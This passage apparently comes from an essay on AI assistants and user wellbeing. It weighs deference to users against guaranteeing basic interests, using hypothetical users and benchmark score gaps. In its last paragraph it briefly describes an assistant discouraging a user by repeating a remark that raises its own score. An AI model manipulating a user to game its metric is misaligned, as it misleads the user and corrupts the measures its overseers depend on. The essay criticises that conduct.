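The case for deferring to users is strong. Ana knows far more about her own life than the assistant does, and she has to live with the results. A careers adviser who misjudges what is good for people affects only his own clients, but if the developers of a popular assistant made the same mistake, it would affect millions. The flourishing benchmarks show how easily a disputable view of the good life can influence a score. The same models' scores differed by an average of 17 points between the general and Christian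 criteria.

An instruction to defer to the user is incomplete, because developers still have to choose between what she says, what she does and what she would say on reflection. They also have to choose between her preferences before and after the assistant influenced them. Deference also helps people least when they ask for little. If the assistant gives a careful answer only to users who reject the first one, Ana, who rejects it, will get better medical information than Ben, who accepts it, though he may be just as ill.

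The alternative is to guarantee a minimum of objective interests. Hunger, untreated illness, isolation and deception are bad for almost anyone. Developers can protect users from them without deciding how to weigh friendship against achievement, or how good a life must be to be good enough. People may also agree more easily on such basic matters, as the small gap between the two health scores suggests.

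The minimum might grow until it leaves the user little to decide. People can also reasonably sacrifice even basic interests, as Scanlon's monument builder would give up a decent diet. Ana may be right to lose sleep for a year to finish her novel, and an assistant that refused to edit after midnight would be intolerable.

Developers can address much of this worry by applying the minimum to the assistant's conduct rather than to the user's life. The assistant may help Ana work late. If she seems to be endangering her health, it should warn her plainly and then keep editing. It should not mislead her about whether the chapter needs more work, and it should not lower or raise her standards unless she has asked for help changing them. Beyond that, it should follow her aims.

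For Ben, this means telling him that the retraining place exists and what it would involve, and dropping the subject if he declines. Jayamma needs more information than she requests. If she asks about her wages, the assistant should also tell her that the men at the kiln earn more for lighter work. This may well raise what she demands of her employer, but it is true, relevant, and something she can check. Ana's assistant, by contrast, discourages her by repeating a remark that helps its own score. A penalty on every change in aspirations would treat the two cases alike, so developers also need people to read what the assistant said.
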